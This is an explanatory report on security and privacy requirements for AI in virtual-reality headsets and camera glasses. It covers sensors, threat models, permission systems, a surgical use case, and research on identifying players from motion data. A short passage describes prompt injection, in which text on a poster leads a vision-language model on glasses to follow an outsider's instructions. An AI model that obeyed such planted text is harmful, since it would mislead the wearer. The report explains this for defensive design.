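# Security and Privacy Requirements for AI in Virtual and Augmented Reality

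## What headsets and glasses sense, and where AI comes in

Extended reality (XR) covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality. Virtual reality replaces the real surroundings with computer-generated images and sounds. Augmented reality adds text, pictures or sounds to the real surroundings, and mixed reality makes the added objects behave as though they were in the room, so that a virtual cup rests on a real table. XR now also includes camera glasses with an AI assistant, many of which have no display. Samsung, for example, uses Google's Android XR operating system for both its glasses and its headset.

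Every headset and pair of glasses must continuously measure the wearer and their surroundings while in use. AI models use these measurements to track the wearer's hands or produce spoken answers. XR devices need the same protection against theft and tampering as ordinary software. What they need beyond that is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on exactly what they measure.

### The devices on sale in late 2026

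Closed headsets block the wearer's view and replace it with live camera video on displays in front of the eyes, a technique called video passthrough. Apple's Vision Pro and Samsung's Galaxy XR both work this way. The Galaxy XR went on sale in the United States and South Korea in October 2025 at $1,799. AppleInsider's *Apple Vision Pro with M5 review one year later* (2026) describes Apple's platform as on hold, though an October update extended its assistant, Siri AI, to five more languages, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases visionOS 27.2* (2026). Meta sells both headsets and glasses, and Hatton (2026), in *It's the Meta Black Friday sale and it has discounts*, found price cuts on both in late November. Meta's next headset, the Meta VR Glasses, will arrive in spring 2027. Takahashi (2026), in *Meta VR Glasses are coming in spring 2027 with 5K viewing*, reported that it weighs about 100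 grams because the processor, battery and storage sit in a separate puck that clips to a pocket.

Camera glasses look like ordinary spectacles but have a camera, microphones and small speakers in the frame. Meta, which makes them with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, says it has sold millions, and its newest line starts at $299. Samsung's start at $395 (Hall, 2026, *Samsung finally announces prices and dates for its Ray-Ban-rivalling smart glasses*) and go on sale on December 10 (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *サムスン、Gemini搭載スマートグラスを12月10日に米国・韓国で発売*). Google's Gemini model answers the wearer's questions on the Samsung pair. Fortune (2025) quoted Google as saying that such glasses "let you use your camera and microphone to ask Gemini questions about your surroundings". A few models also have a screen. The Ray-Ban Display, which Meta (2025) launched in September 2025, has a small colour display in the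 lens and comes with a wristband that picks up muscle signals, so the wearer can give commands with slight finger movements.

### What the sensors measure

Apple publishes the sensor list of the Vision Pro, and it shows how much a closed headset needs merely to work.

| Sensor | What it measures | What the headset uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Two main cameras | Colour video of the scene ahead | Passthrough, photos and video |
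| Six tracking cameras | Wide views of the room and the hands | Locating the head and following the hands |
| Four eye-tracking cameras | Infrared light reflected from the eyes | Gaze direction |
| TrueDepth camera | Distance to near surfaces | The three-dimensional shape of close objects |
| LiDAR scanner | Distance to walls and furniture, from the travel time of laser light | A model of the room |
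| Four inertial measurement units | Acceleration and rotation | Head movement between camera images |
| Ambient light and flicker sensors | Brightness and the pulsing of lamps | Adjusting the displays and cameras |
| Six microphones | Speech and room sound | Voice commands and calls |

The Galaxy XR has almost the same sensors, with a fifth inertial unit. Glasses have far fewer. TechCabal's *Every product announced at Meta Connect 2025* lists a 12-megapixel camera and six microphones for the Ray-Ban Display. People wear glasses in the street and in other people's homes, where the camera captures bystanders (people the device senses who are not using it), so having fewer sensors does not make glasses more private than headsets.

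Eye tracking and room mapping have no close counterpart on most phones. To track the eyes, light-emitting diodes project invisible infrared patterns onto each eye, cameras photograph the reflections, and software works out where the wearer is looking. The wearer can then select a button by looking at it. In *Eyes, Hands & Privacy*, Apple promises that gaze does not go to apps, websites or the company itself, and that an app must ask before it receives the structure and movements of the hands. Apple also uses the iris as a login, in place of a password. To map the room, the headset builds a mesh of small connected polygons that follows the walls and furniture, and uses it to warn of obstacles and cast believable shadows. According to Apple's privacy overview, which 9to5Mac quoted, the mesh stays on the device and is encrypted with the passcode if the wearer has set one. Apps cannot see the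 surroundings by default, but an app that has taken over the whole view can do so with permission.

The most basic measurement is where the head and hands are. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement in consumer virtual reality. The system records the position of the headset and each of the two hand controllers along three axes, and their orientation about three axes. This gives 18 values per frame, at 60 to 144 frames per second. This stream is the wearer's motion telemetry.

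At 90 frames a second, the system produces 18 × 90 = 1,620 numbers of motion data every second, or about 1.9 million in a 20-minute session. The total would be 1.3 million at the slow end of the frame-rate range and 3.1 million at the fast end. At four bytes per number, the 1.9 million numbers take up less than 8 megabytes, roughly the size of a couple of phone photographs. By comparison, two 6.5-megapixel passthrough cameras running at only 30 frames a second produce 390 million pixels per second. Storing everyone's motion data therefore costs next to nothing, whereas storing their passthrough video would be a serious expense. This matters because motion alone can identify people.

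### One cycle, from sensor to display

When someone in a closed headset looks at a virtual button and taps two fingers together, the cameras and inertial units take readings. AI first comes in with the perception software, which reduces these readings to a head position, a set of finger joints and a point of gaze. Neural networks find the finger joints in the tracking cameras' images and estimate the direction of gaze from the infrared images. Other software follows fixed features of the room, such as the corner of a table, from one image to the next to calculate how the head moved, and the inertial readings cover the movement between images.

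The operating system matches the gaze to the button and the finger tap to a click, and the application responds, say by opening a door in a game. The graphics chip draws the new scene twice, once for each eye. If passthrough is on, the headset blends the drawing with the camera video. It also adjusts the sound to the new head position. Then the cycle repeats. Nair and colleagues describe a further step in multiplayer games, where the application also sends the motion telemetry to a server, which forwards it to the other players' devices so they can draw the wearer's avatar. Strangers' devices therefore receive a somewhat reduced version of the data used to render the wearer's own view. The game has to send some data of this kind to show players to each other.

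With camera glasses, the cycle is slower and reaches further. For example, the wearer looks at a sign in a foreign language and asks what it means. A speech-recognition model turns the question into text, the camera takes a picture, and both go to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The VLM converts the picture into a sequence of numerical codes of the same kind it uses for words, and processes the two together. A speech synthesiser then reads the answer aloud through the speakers.

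Little of this processing can happen inside the frame. In Samsung's *Inside the Engineering Behind Intelligent Eyewear* (2026), James Choi, the company's head of XR research, explains that the glasses share processing with the connected phone, and a company note adds that features may need a network connection. According to Apple's Vision Pro user guide, the headset sends more complex AI requests to Private Cloud Compute, a set of Apple servers with larger models, and Apple neither stores the data there nor has access to it. These are the companies' own descriptions, not the results of independent tests.

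AI also generates content for the wearer to see. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence meets Extended Reality* (Ning, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) screened 673 articles and selected 26 that combined XR devices with generative AI, which creates text, images or other content. Design applications made up 43% of the collection, and education and training 17%. In one system, the wearer draws a rough sketch in the air and describes it aloud, and the software returns a solid three-dimensional model. The review found that most systems produced a single kind of output from input captured at a single moment, and it listed security and privacy among the areas researchers had yet to explore. The search ended in April 2025, so the review is a better guide to laboratory work at that time than to the assistants now on sale.

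### How much time and power is left for security

The fast cycle has a hard deadline. Apple puts the Vision Pro's "photon-to-photon" latency, the time between light entering an outward camera and the matching light leaving the display, at 12 milliseconds. WiFi HiFi's *Apple Vision Pro* reports that a dedicated chip takes in the data from 12 cameras, five other sensors and six microphones within that time. The display shows up to 120 images a second, or one every 8.3 milliseconds.

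Headsets must update the picture quickly because the wearer's head keeps moving. If the head turns at 100 degrees a second, a picture that is 12 milliseconds old is 1.2 degrees out of place. At 50 milliseconds the error is 5 degrees, about the width of three fingers held at arm's length. The movement the wearer sees then differs from the movement the inner ear senses, and this mismatch can cause cybersickness (nausea, dizziness and eye strain from immersive displays). A wearer who reaches for a real cup while watching delayed passthrough video may also miss it.

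Any security check that must finish before the picture appears has to fit inside the same few milliseconds. Checking whether an app has permission to use the hand data is easily fast enough, but having a large AI model inspect every camera image for signs of manipulation is not, if the model needs half a second per image. The model could instead examine a sample of the images in parallel, but its warning would come after the wearer had seen the picture and perhaps acted on it. Question-and-answer glasses allow more time for checks, since someone waiting for a spoken reply will hardly notice a few extra tenths of a second.

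Power is the tighter limit there. Samsung claims up to nine hours of active use for its glasses, Meta claims over eight for its newest line, and TechCabal gives six for the Ray-Ban Display. Closed headsets have shorter battery life. The Vision Pro plays video for up to three hours, according to AppleInsider's *M5 Apple Vision Pro vs. M2 Apple Vision Pro*, and the Galaxy XR manages about two hours of general use. A background check that raised the power draw by 5% would take nearly nine minutes off those three hours and produce more heat on a device that touches the face. Samsung's engineers put graphite in the left side of the frame to keep the processor's heat away from the skin.

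Headsets and glasses can save power by sending data to another device for processing. eWeek's *Samsung Reveals 'Galaxy Glasses'* says that relying on the phone makes lighter frames and longer battery life possible. But each transfer spreads the data more widely and adds a radio link and another machine to secure.

### Security terms, on a phone and on a face

Security engineers usually divide their task into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the data. Besides messages, a headset has to protect the plan of the wearer's bedroom and a record of what the wearer looked at and for how long, whereas a phone's banking app has to protect the balance and payments.

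Integrity means that nobody can alter data or programs without permission. If an attacker changes the amount of a transfer in the banking app, the customer can dispute it afterwards, but an attacker who shifts the virtual boundary of the safe play area may send the wearer into a wall. Availability means that the system works when people need it. A banking app that crashes is a nuisance until it restarts, whereas a wearer whose passthrough goes black on a staircase is in immediate danger.

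Two attacks on integrity are specific to AI. One uses an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. A classifier sorts images by numerical patterns in the pixels, which may differ from the features a person would use. The attacker searches for a small change that makes the model put the image in a different category. For example, a printed sticker can be enough to make a model label one road sign as another, while people still read the sign correctly.

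In prompt injection, by contrast, an outsider places text in a model's input, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence, with no reliable boundary between them. A VLM can read text in pictures, so the outsider's text might be on a poster. If the wearer asks the glasses about the poster, the answer may be whatever the poster's designer wanted. An attacker can carry out either attack by putting something in front of the camera, without breaking into the device.

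### Four claims to test

Writers on XR security tend to assume that these devices are fundamentally different from conventional software. Their argument rests mostly on four claims, each more complicated than it sounds.

Wearers cannot switch off some sensing without losing the function it supports. A headset that does not track the head cannot draw the right view, though glasses can still play music with the camera off. Even when sensing is necessary, the device may not have to share the data with apps. If Apple's description of eye tracking holds, the wearer's gaze can control the interface without any app receiving the gaze data. Testing is therefore needed to find out how close to the sensor the data can stay while applications still work.

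Another claim is that bodily traits such as an iris or arm length, unlike a password, cannot be replaced after a leak. The claim is harder to apply to movement, because software can distort the recorded motion before passing it on. Whether that protects anyone without ruining the game has to be tested.

The third claim is that bystanders never agreed to be recorded. Samsung's glasses have an outward-facing light that shows when they are recording, and they stop recording if something covers it. The light can notify bystanders who see it and know what it means, but it doesn't obtain their consent. Phones raise the same problem, so the claim must be that glasses make it worse by recording from eye level without anyone visibly holding up a camera.

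The last claim is that errors can cause physical harm. This is also true of cars and medical devices, whose makers have decades of safety engineering behind them. A headset is unusual because its software supplies the view that the wearer would use to notice an error. A list of sensors is not enough to determine how often this leads to injury or whether an attacker can cause it deliberately.

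## Threat models: who can see the data and who can alter it

An attacker who wrote a headset game can do things that an attacker who only plays it cannot. Security engineers begin with a threat model, which states what needs protection (the assets), who might attack it, what each attacker can reach, and which parts of the system the designers have decided to trust. They then derive requirements for each asset. For example, if the wearer's gaze is an asset and an installed application might misuse it, the system must either withhold gaze data from the application or provide a version that reveals nothing harmful. *Software Engineering Practice in the Virtual Reality/Augmented Reality Software Life Cycle* (Guo, Wu et al., 2026) divides the behavioural goals of such software into those to achieve and those to avoid. Most security requirements specify behaviour to avoid.

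The choice of which machines to trust affects how data must be protected before it leaves the headset. *Privatar* (2026), a design for moving some of the work of multi-user virtual reality off the headset, assumes that wearers trust only their own headset and no other machine, even on the same local network. The headset must therefore randomise facial data before releasing any of it. A design that also trusted a computer on the local network could send that computer the data unaltered.

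### Four observers along the data's path

Garrido, Nair and Song (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review), draw on 23 earlier papers to build a threat model for virtual reality. They follow the data outward from the sensors and name four parties that handle it in normal operation, without having to break in.

| Observer | Can read | Can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Device: whoever controls the headset and its firmware | Raw readings from every sensor, but not the application's network traffic | The data that applications receive, and the images and sound that reach the wearer |
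| Application: its developer, or a malicious library inside it | Processed tracking data, sound and, in reduced form, video | The images it draws and the data it sends to the server |
| Server | Motion, voice and other data from the application, but no video | Whatever it forwards to other users |
| Other users | The wearer's movements, voice and behaviour, as the server relays them | Their own behaviour towards the wearer |

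Each later observer usually sees less because every stage filters and compresses the data. Network traffic is an exception under the assumption, also made in *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design* (2022), that whoever controls the firmware cannot read what an application sends over the network. This probably understates the device maker's access, since on a standalone headset the company that controls the operating system could presumably read the data before the application encrypts it.

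*Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) notes that as data passes from the headset to servers and then to other users, its quality falls, but attacks become easier to carry out and conceal. Nair and colleagues point out that attacks by servers and other users are among the hardest to detect because they happen on remote machines. Researchers can take a headset apart and study its firmware, as *Going Incognito in the Metaverse* (2022) notes, but they cannot inspect a stranger's computer.

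One party can hold several of the four roles. A company that makes a headset, a game for it and the game's server holds three, so a rule that keeps data from "the server" achieves little unless it also binds the company's other departments. Other users can also alter more than the table suggests. *That Doesn't Go There*, by Slocum, Zhang and colleagues, describes attacks on augmented reality systems in which several people see the same virtual objects. The attacks could reliably read and change the shared state, the common record behind those objects.

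Camera glasses fit the scheme badly. If they send a picture to a VLM on a company's server, the server receives the kind of data that the scheme assumes never reaches it. The scheme also has no clear place for bystanders in the picture, since Garrido and colleagues are concerned with attackers who identify and profile users.

### Three adversaries and three places to intervene

A later review, *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026), sorts the adversaries in 134 papers on motion data into three kinds, according to when they get the data. The device adversary has the best data and may control whether protection is switched on, but it is usually an identifiable company with a reputation and legal duties. Real-time adversaries are developers who receive motion data through the system's interfaces, and other users who film an avatar and recover the joint positions from the video. They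 are difficult to trace, though a short clip from a bad angle may not reveal much. After-the-fact adversaries work from research datasets, application logs or game leaderboards. They are limited to what was recorded, but if the recording is public, nobody may ever know who analysed it.

This last group is easy to miss in a threat model that follows live data, because the data seems to stop at the other player's headset. A player who quit a game years ago may still have recordings on its leaderboard. Protecting them requires rules on what to store, how long to keep it and what to publish.

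Ibragimov and colleagues also identify three points at which data can be protected. Before sensing, wearers can change their gait with different footwear or obscure the eye-tracking cameras. No adversary then receives the original movement, but the wearer has to accept discomfort or worse tracking. Live-stream protection changes the motion data after the headset has measured it and before applications or other users receive it. It has to keep up with the display, and it does not protect against the device adversary. Protection of stored data can take longer, so it can use slow calculations and formal guarantees such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit, set by a parameter ε, on how much a released result can depend on one person's data. It does not protect against anyone who already has the original data.

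Only defences that act before the sensors collect data work against the device adversary, and just three of the 50 defence papers in the review take this approach. That is understandable, since few people will pay for a headset and then disable part of it. To restrain the maker, most wearers will have to rely on law, outside inspection and hardware that limits what the firmware can collect.

### When the application needs the identifying data

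Phone permissions are meant to limit each application to the data it needs. If a torch app asks for the contact list, the owner can refuse and still use the torch. Limiting data this way is harder in augmented reality, even when an app doesn't identify anyone. In *Erebus*, Kim, Goutam and colleagues studied 45 popular augmented reality apps and found that 25 detect flat surfaces and only three track faces, yet developers must request access to the whole camera. The furniture app IKEA Place needs the room's surfaces, dimensions and lighting, but it can also capture a credit card on the table. Hu, Iosifescu and LiKamWa (2021) observe in *LensCap* that an app with camera and internet access could collect images without the user noticing. *User Understanding of Privacy Permissions in Mobile Augmented Reality* (2025) adds that collection can be continuous, so a single "allow" may cover hours of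 home life.

Those are complaints about coarse permissions, and finer ones could answer them. The central argument for treating XR differently is stronger:

1. A permission protects the wearer only by withholding data.
2. A multiplayer game cannot work without the wearer's head and hand movements.
3. Those movements can identify the wearer.
4. So any permission that lets the game work also lets it identify the wearer.

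How well movement identifies people is an empirical question. The argument's reasoning is weakest at its second step, because the game may need only a few facts about the movements rather than the movements themselves.

### Events in place of streams

*Enabling Fine-Grained Permissions for Augmented Reality Applications With Recognizers* (Jana, Molnar and colleagues, 2013) proposed that the operating system withhold the camera feed from applications and run a set of recognisers, programs that each look for one kind of thing. An application subscribes to a recogniser and receives an event when the recogniser finds something. For example, an application that draws hats on people could get about 100 points outlining each face without receiving any images of the room.

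The researchers reviewed 87 games and other applications for Microsoft's Kinect, a camera that tracked players in front of a television. Four recognisers (body skeleton, hand position, a blurred outline of the person, and voice commands) would have been enough for about 90% of them, and none needed continuous raw video. The slowdown was small, with a skeleton application running at 28.7 frames a second instead of 29.6. The proposal therefore compares very well with coarse camera permissions.

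The recogniser offers less protection against the risks of sharing movement data, because 94% of the applications needed the skeleton, which is itself motion data. It removes the user's face and the medicine bottle on the shelf, but still gives the application labelled movements. Users may not object to this. When Jana and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures and asked which was more sensitive, skeletons and hand positions ranked as the least sensitive. In a separate test, 152 people watched a video of what a skeleton application receives. Four in five understood that it could see their body position, but only 47% realised that it could follow their hands.

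A stricter version would pass on only "hand closed", not the hand's position. Brisk play might produce two or three such events a second, compared with 1,620 numbers a second for ordinary motion telemetry. The timing of the events could still reveal something about the person, though surely much less. A recipe viewer could run well on these events alone, but a tennis game needs the speed and angle of the swing to determine where the ball goes. The operating system might draw the player's own hands and keep their positions from the game, but the opponent's headset would still need the movements to animate the avatar. The argument therefore holds for applications whose content is movement, but not for the many that use movement only to press buttons.

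Recognisers also make mistakes, and a false positive may send an application pixels it should not receive. One standard face detector wrongly found faces in 10.6% of a set of pictures of objects. Blurring the pictures first reduced this to 6% but raised an eye detector's false positive rate from 35% to 83%.

Erebus, the access-control system that Kim and colleagues built for Google's augmented reality software on Android, adds conditions of time, place and person. A policy might let a game detect QR codes only at home in the evening. If the application requests abstract data, such as the position of a tabletop, Erebus checks the policy and returns the data if allowed. If the application requests the camera image, Erebus finds the permitted object and blanks out all the pixels outside it. To reduce false alarms, it combines the detector's confidence over several images. For example, two independent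 scores of 0.7 and 0.6 give (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), or about 0.78.

Kim and colleagues tried it on five applications modelled on commercial ones. An abstract request took 0.35 milliseconds instead of 0.18, a difference nobody would notice. Filtering a camera image took about 29 milliseconds. The wearer's view doesn't have to wait for the filtering, because the system shows the camera picture itself, but a label that depends on the filtered image could trail a head turning at 100 degrees a second by 2.9 degrees. They concentrated on the camera and left open whether ordinary people can write policies that do what they intend.

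To enforce "only at home and only for the owner", the operating system must be able to identify the home and recognise the owner's face. Erebus therefore gives applications less data but the platform more, which is worthwhile only for someone who trusts the platform. Newer designs make the same trade-off. *Verifiable Access Control for Augmented Reality Localization and Mapping* (2022) covers room maps and denies applications the map points in a shared bathroom or someone else's bedroom. *VisGuardian* (2026) covers the front cameras of glasses worn at home, with controls that apply to groups of objects.

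### Limits on what applications may display

An application can still draw a cartoon over a real staircase. Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues built Arya, a prototype platform that checks what applications display (*Securing Augmented Reality Output*, 2017). They wrote ten policies, most adapted from existing guidance such as Microsoft's advice to headset developers and American rules on workplace exits. Each policy pairs a condition with an action. For example, one policy makes a virtual object fully transparent if it covers an exit sign. Arya has to repeat some checks for every frame, because a pedestrian can walk behind a virtual object that has not moved.

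Policies can conflict when one rule's action triggers another. For example, a rule that moved an advertisement off a pedestrian might push it onto a road sign, which a second rule forbids. Lebeck and colleagues avoided this by allowing policies only to make content less intrusive, by shrinking it, slowing it down, making it more transparent or removing it. If one policy caps an object's opacity at 50% and another at 30%, then 30% satisfies both. A badly written policy can still hide something useful, but it cannot put a new obstacle in front of the wearer.

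The design of the Arya platform involves a conflict between safety and privacy. An application should be told when the platform has hidden its content, so it can react. But if Arya reported that an object had vanished because it covered a pedestrian, the report would reveal that a pedestrian was there. Arya therefore reports the change in opacity but not the reason. Some information probably still leaks, since an application could place invisible-looking objects around the view and check which ones trigger a change.

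In simulated scenes of a home, a car and an office, Arya enforced nine of the ten policies; the prototype had no suitable user input for testing the tenth. The simulation gave Arya the exact position of every person and sign, so the test left out the errors of real recognition. Arya also could not rank a collision warning above a game. Seven years later, *When the User Is Inside the User Interface* (Cheng, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) still discussed defences for augmented reality interfaces as future work.

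### A headset for the operating theatre

The principle that showing less is safer fails when the wearer relies on the display. A surgeon, for example, may rely on a headset that lines up a patient's scan with the body and draws the planned cut. *Beyond the Headset* (Anjum and Mahmud, 2026), a review of 65 papers on XR security in healthcare, reports that overlays can guide surgeons with sub-millimetre precision. It also found few security experiments in clinical settings, so the requirements here have to come from reasoning about the assets.

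Both systems hold patient data. The records program must limit each file to the staff who need it, log every access and encrypt what it stores, and the headset must do the same for the scan. But the headset also films the room, including the nurses' faces and perhaps another patient's name on a whiteboard. The guidance application needs the shape of the operating field and the position of a few markers, so the headset's operating system should give it only those. The headset should crop any video before sending it to a remote colleague.

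The closest equivalent to a gaze log in a records program is the log of which pages a doctor opened. A gaze log would reveal much more, including whether a surgeon looked at a bleeding vessel and for how long, and both employers and lawyers would find uses for it. Where gaze only operates menus, the headset should pass on the chosen item and delete all other gaze data. Accident investigators may want the full gaze log, however, so the hospital has to decide before the first operation whether to keep it, since data the headset doesn't keep can't be recovered later.

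Suppose the surgical team can accept an error of 1 millimetre in the overlay's position at a point 10 centimetres from the marker that anchors it. Rotating the overlay by an angle θ moves that point by about 100 × tan θ millimetres, so θ must stay below 0.57 degrees, even with no other source of error. An attacker could exceed this limit without changing any stored data, either by nudging the marker or by delaying genuine position data. Encryption and access control do much to protect a drug dose in a records program, but they would detect neither attack. A pharmacist may also catch a wrong dose before the patient receives it, whereas the surgeon may already be cutting when the overlay shifts. The headset therefore needs a second, independent reference for the patient's position, and must warn the surgeon and remove the overlay when the two references disagree by more than the tolerance.

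Availability is more urgent for a surgical headset than for hospital records. A hospital can work from paper for an hour when its records program fails, but a surgeon wearing a closed headset loses sight of the patient as soon as it loses power. The surgeon must be able to see without electricity, through either transparent lenses or a visor that flips up quickly. The headset should load the whole plan before the first cut, in case the network fails, and install no updates during the operation. The team must also be able to finish the operation without the headset's guidance.

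These requirements conflict. The position check protects the patient from a misplaced overlay, but anyone who can disturb the second reference can now switch the guidance off. A wider tolerance makes that harder, but it also makes a real misalignment easier to miss. The same problem occurs in a milder form in records programs that lock an account after several wrong passwords, because someone can lock out a doctor by entering wrong passwords on purpose.

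A threat model is good for finding such conflicts and for exposing gaps in the requirements. Four observers might each read, alter or block the patient data, gaze or overlay. That gives 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations, and an engineer can check whether any requirement covers each one. Anjum and Mahmud do something similar for the research literature, using a catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems, because in both fields a digital fault can injure someone. The check is only as complete as the lists behind it, so a team that forgot to list nurses among the people who could be harmed would check all 36 combinations and still not protect them.

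None of the boxes gives the probability that somebody will deliberately move a marker, or the number of patients who would be harmed. Matching each threat with a remedy doesn't supply these figures either. *A defensive model and implementation baseline for the metaverse* (Qamar et al., 2025) pairs stalking with cloned avatars that disguise the user, which shows that a countermeasure exists but not whether it would stop a determined stalker. Anjum and Mahmud propose a risk score for XR in healthcare, after finding that over 70% of countermeasures lacked a standardised risk evaluation. A score can rank threats, but its inputs remain expert judgement until someone counts attacks or stages them. Likewise, a threat model can list other players as observers without any data, but finding out how many seconds of movement they would need to recognise someone requires recordings of real players.

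## Recordings of real players: how well motion identifies people

Ten seconds of movement are usually enough to pick out a player from more than 50,000 others on a leaderboard for the popular game Beat Saber. Players of the game hold a virtual sword in each hand and slice blocks that fly towards them in time with music. BeatLeader, an unofficial add-on, ranks their scores and attaches a recording of the player's head and hand movements to each one, so that other players can check for cheating. Nair and colleagues obtained 2,669,886 of these recordings, of 55,541 people who lived in over 40 countries and used more than 20 types of headset. The largest comparable earlier study had 511 people, all in a laboratory.

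### Matching a swing to a name

The recordings made up 713,013 sessions, with a new session starting whenever a player had paused for more than ten minutes. The researchers used about 70% of each player's sessions for training and the rest for tuning and testing. Without this separation, a model could simply learn where in the room the player stood that day. (Some players had only one recording, and it is unclear how they fit into this scheme.)

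The model works on one sliced block at a time, using the second before the cut and the second after it. For each second, it represents the head and each hand with seven numbers, three for position and four for orientation, and summarizes each number with five statistics, such as the maximum and the average. That gives 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 features per second, or 210 in total. Another 22 features describe the game itself, including the block's position and the speed and angle of the cut, because a high reach is hard to interpret without knowing the block's height. In a trial with 500 players, movement features alone identified the player from a single sample 80.1% of the time, game features alone 14.8%, and all 232 features together 93.2%.

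A single classifier covering all players would have taken over a week to train and needed nearly 4 terabytes of memory, so Nair and colleagues trained ten classifiers on about 5,500 players each. Every classifier returns a name, even for a player outside its group, but the one trained on the right player usually gives the highest probability. They then shuffled the players into ten new groups, trained ten more classifiers and, in effect, multiplied the probabilities from the two rounds. If the first round gives Anna 0.6 and Ben 0.5, and the second gives Anna 0.7 and Ben 0.1, Anna scores 0.42 and Ben 0.05. The second round helps because a wrong player who scores high by chance in one group rarely does so again in another. Adding five classifiers to separate players whom the first twenty tended to confuse raised accuracy from 91.0% to 94.33%.

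| Movement observed | Correct player named | Players misidentified, out of 55,541 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.45% | about 28,600 |
| 10 seconds | 73.20% | about 14,900 |
| 60 seconds | 92.78% | about 4,000 |
| 100 seconds | 94.33% | about 3,150 |

A random guess would be right once in 55,541 attempts, so the best result is more than 50,000 times better than chance. It still misidentifies about 3,150 people. Those errors would matter little to an advertiser, but a game company that banned cheaters on this evidence would also ban many innocent players. An investigator with other clues might need only a shortlist, and the right player was among the model's top three candidates 97.25% of the time.

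### Height, reach and habit

The two most useful features were the headset's greatest height before and after the cut, which mostly reflect how tall the player is. The next six seem to measure arm reach. Nair and colleagues estimate that these eight features carry about 12 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 4,000 people (2^12), but distinguishing 55,541 people takes nearly 16 bits.

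Height can identify someone in a small group because few people share the same height. Suppose that heights are spread evenly over 40 centimetres and the headset measures them to the nearest centimetre. In a group of five, the chance that nobody else has a given person's height is (39/40)⁴, or about 90%. Among 55,541 players, about 1,400 would share each centimetre, and more would in the middle of the range, where real heights cluster. Arm length reduces the number of possible matches further, but the model has to identify people mostly by how they move. Body measurements accounted for 22.9% of the model's performance, movement for 73.9% and the game features for the rest.

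An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Understanding User Identification in Virtual Reality Through Behavioral Biometrics*, Liebers, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021) gave all users virtual bodies with the same proportions. Identification generally improved, in some cases by up to 38%, so people were evidently recognisable by more than their body size.

Players become easier to identify with practice. The model recognised players with 100 or more recordings over 99.5% of the time, but was much less accurate for those with five or fewer. More training data cannot fully explain the difference, because five minutes of play supplied all the samples the model used per player. Nair and colleagues think that experienced players have developed a repeatable style. If so, the people who use virtual reality most are also the easiest to track.

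### Guessing a player's age, income and health

The recordings can reveal personal attributes as well as identity. Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, surveyed 1,006 BeatLeader users about their bodies, backgrounds, health and habits, then tried to infer the answers from movement alone. They turned 50 of the answers into either-or questions, such as "never married" versus all other answers. For numerical answers like height, they usually left out people in the middle of the range. Each test had equal numbers in both groups, so guessing would score 50%. The model used the first 1,024 frames of a recording, about 11 seconds at 90 frames a second, and the researchers averaged its predictions over up to 100 recordings per player.

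| Attribute | Players classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Height | 86.7% |
| Weight | 85.0% |
| Country | 81.7% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Employment status | 71.7% |
| Ethnicity | 70.0% |
| Income | 68.8% |
| Substance use | 64.0% |
| Sex | 63.0% |
| Any mental disability | 63.0% |
| Political orientation | 58.0% |
| Has had COVID-19 | 55.0% (not distinguishable from chance) |

Forty-one of the 50 results beat chance at the conventional 5% level. Luck alone would produce only two or three, so most of these are real effects. The significance figures are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers repeated each test on three to seven random selections of players, and the same person could appear in more than one selection.

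The weaker results reveal little about any one player. If 20% of players have a mental disability, and the model's 63% accuracy is the same for players with and without one, it would flag 126 of the 200 players in every 1,000 who have a disability and 296 of the 800 who do not. A flagged player would have a 30% chance of having a disability, up from 20%. That is a poor diagnosis, but an insurer or advertiser sorting thousands of people could still profit from it.

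A model may also guess an attribute correctly without detecting that attribute in the movement. Marital status and employment both correlate with age, so a model that detects age will do fairly well on all three. This makes no difference to someone whose employer or insurer buys the guess, but it matters for designing a defence, because hiding age might hide the other two as well.

The survey's model correctly identified a player's headset 76.7% of the time and controllers 85.0% of the time from movement alone. The identification study's model was not given the make of headset, but most players presumably used the same equipment in their training and test sessions. The model may therefore have identified players partly by their equipment, and a player who bought a new headset might be harder to identify. On the other hand, some people probably had two accounts, and the test would have counted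 a match to the other account as an error.

### Strangers outside the list

All these players had chosen to install an add-on for competitive players of a single game, and over 80% of those who answered the survey were male. It is unclear whether the results apply to beginners or to meetings in virtual reality.

The main experiment also used closed-set identification, meaning that the model picked each person from a fixed list known to contain them. Someone trying to unmask an anonymous avatar can't be sure that the person is on the list. The classifier would return a name even for someone who had never played Beat Saber, so the attacker needs a way to tell a real match from the most similar stranger. If a comparison wrongly matched only one stranger in a thousand, a search through 55,541 players would still produce about 56 false matches. The 94.33% accuracy doesn't measure how often such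 false matches would occur.

### Recognition weeks later

People's movements change, and the small studies that followed people over time found that models became much worse at identifying them. Liebers, Burschik and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Stability of Behavioral Biometrics in Virtual Reality*, asked people to play the same Beat Saber song at home at least twice a week for eight weeks, and analysed the recordings of 15 of them. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines how often the model is right when it names someone with how many of that person's recordings it finds. A model trained on the first session scored 86% when tested within that session, 71% on the second session and 48% on the fourth. For the eight people who completed at least eight sessions, the score fell to 27% by the eighth, about twice what guessing would give. A model trained on all seven earlier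 sessions scored 71% on the eighth.

Most of the 15 players had little experience of the game, and some visibly changed how they moved as they learned it. One player's head moved much less by the middle of the study. This would fit the finding that experienced players are easier to identify. But the players whose scores improved most were not the ones the model stopped recognizing, and 15 people are too few to settle whether learning the game affects identification. Liebers and colleagues also removed each player's absolute height from the data, which an attacker would have no reason to do.

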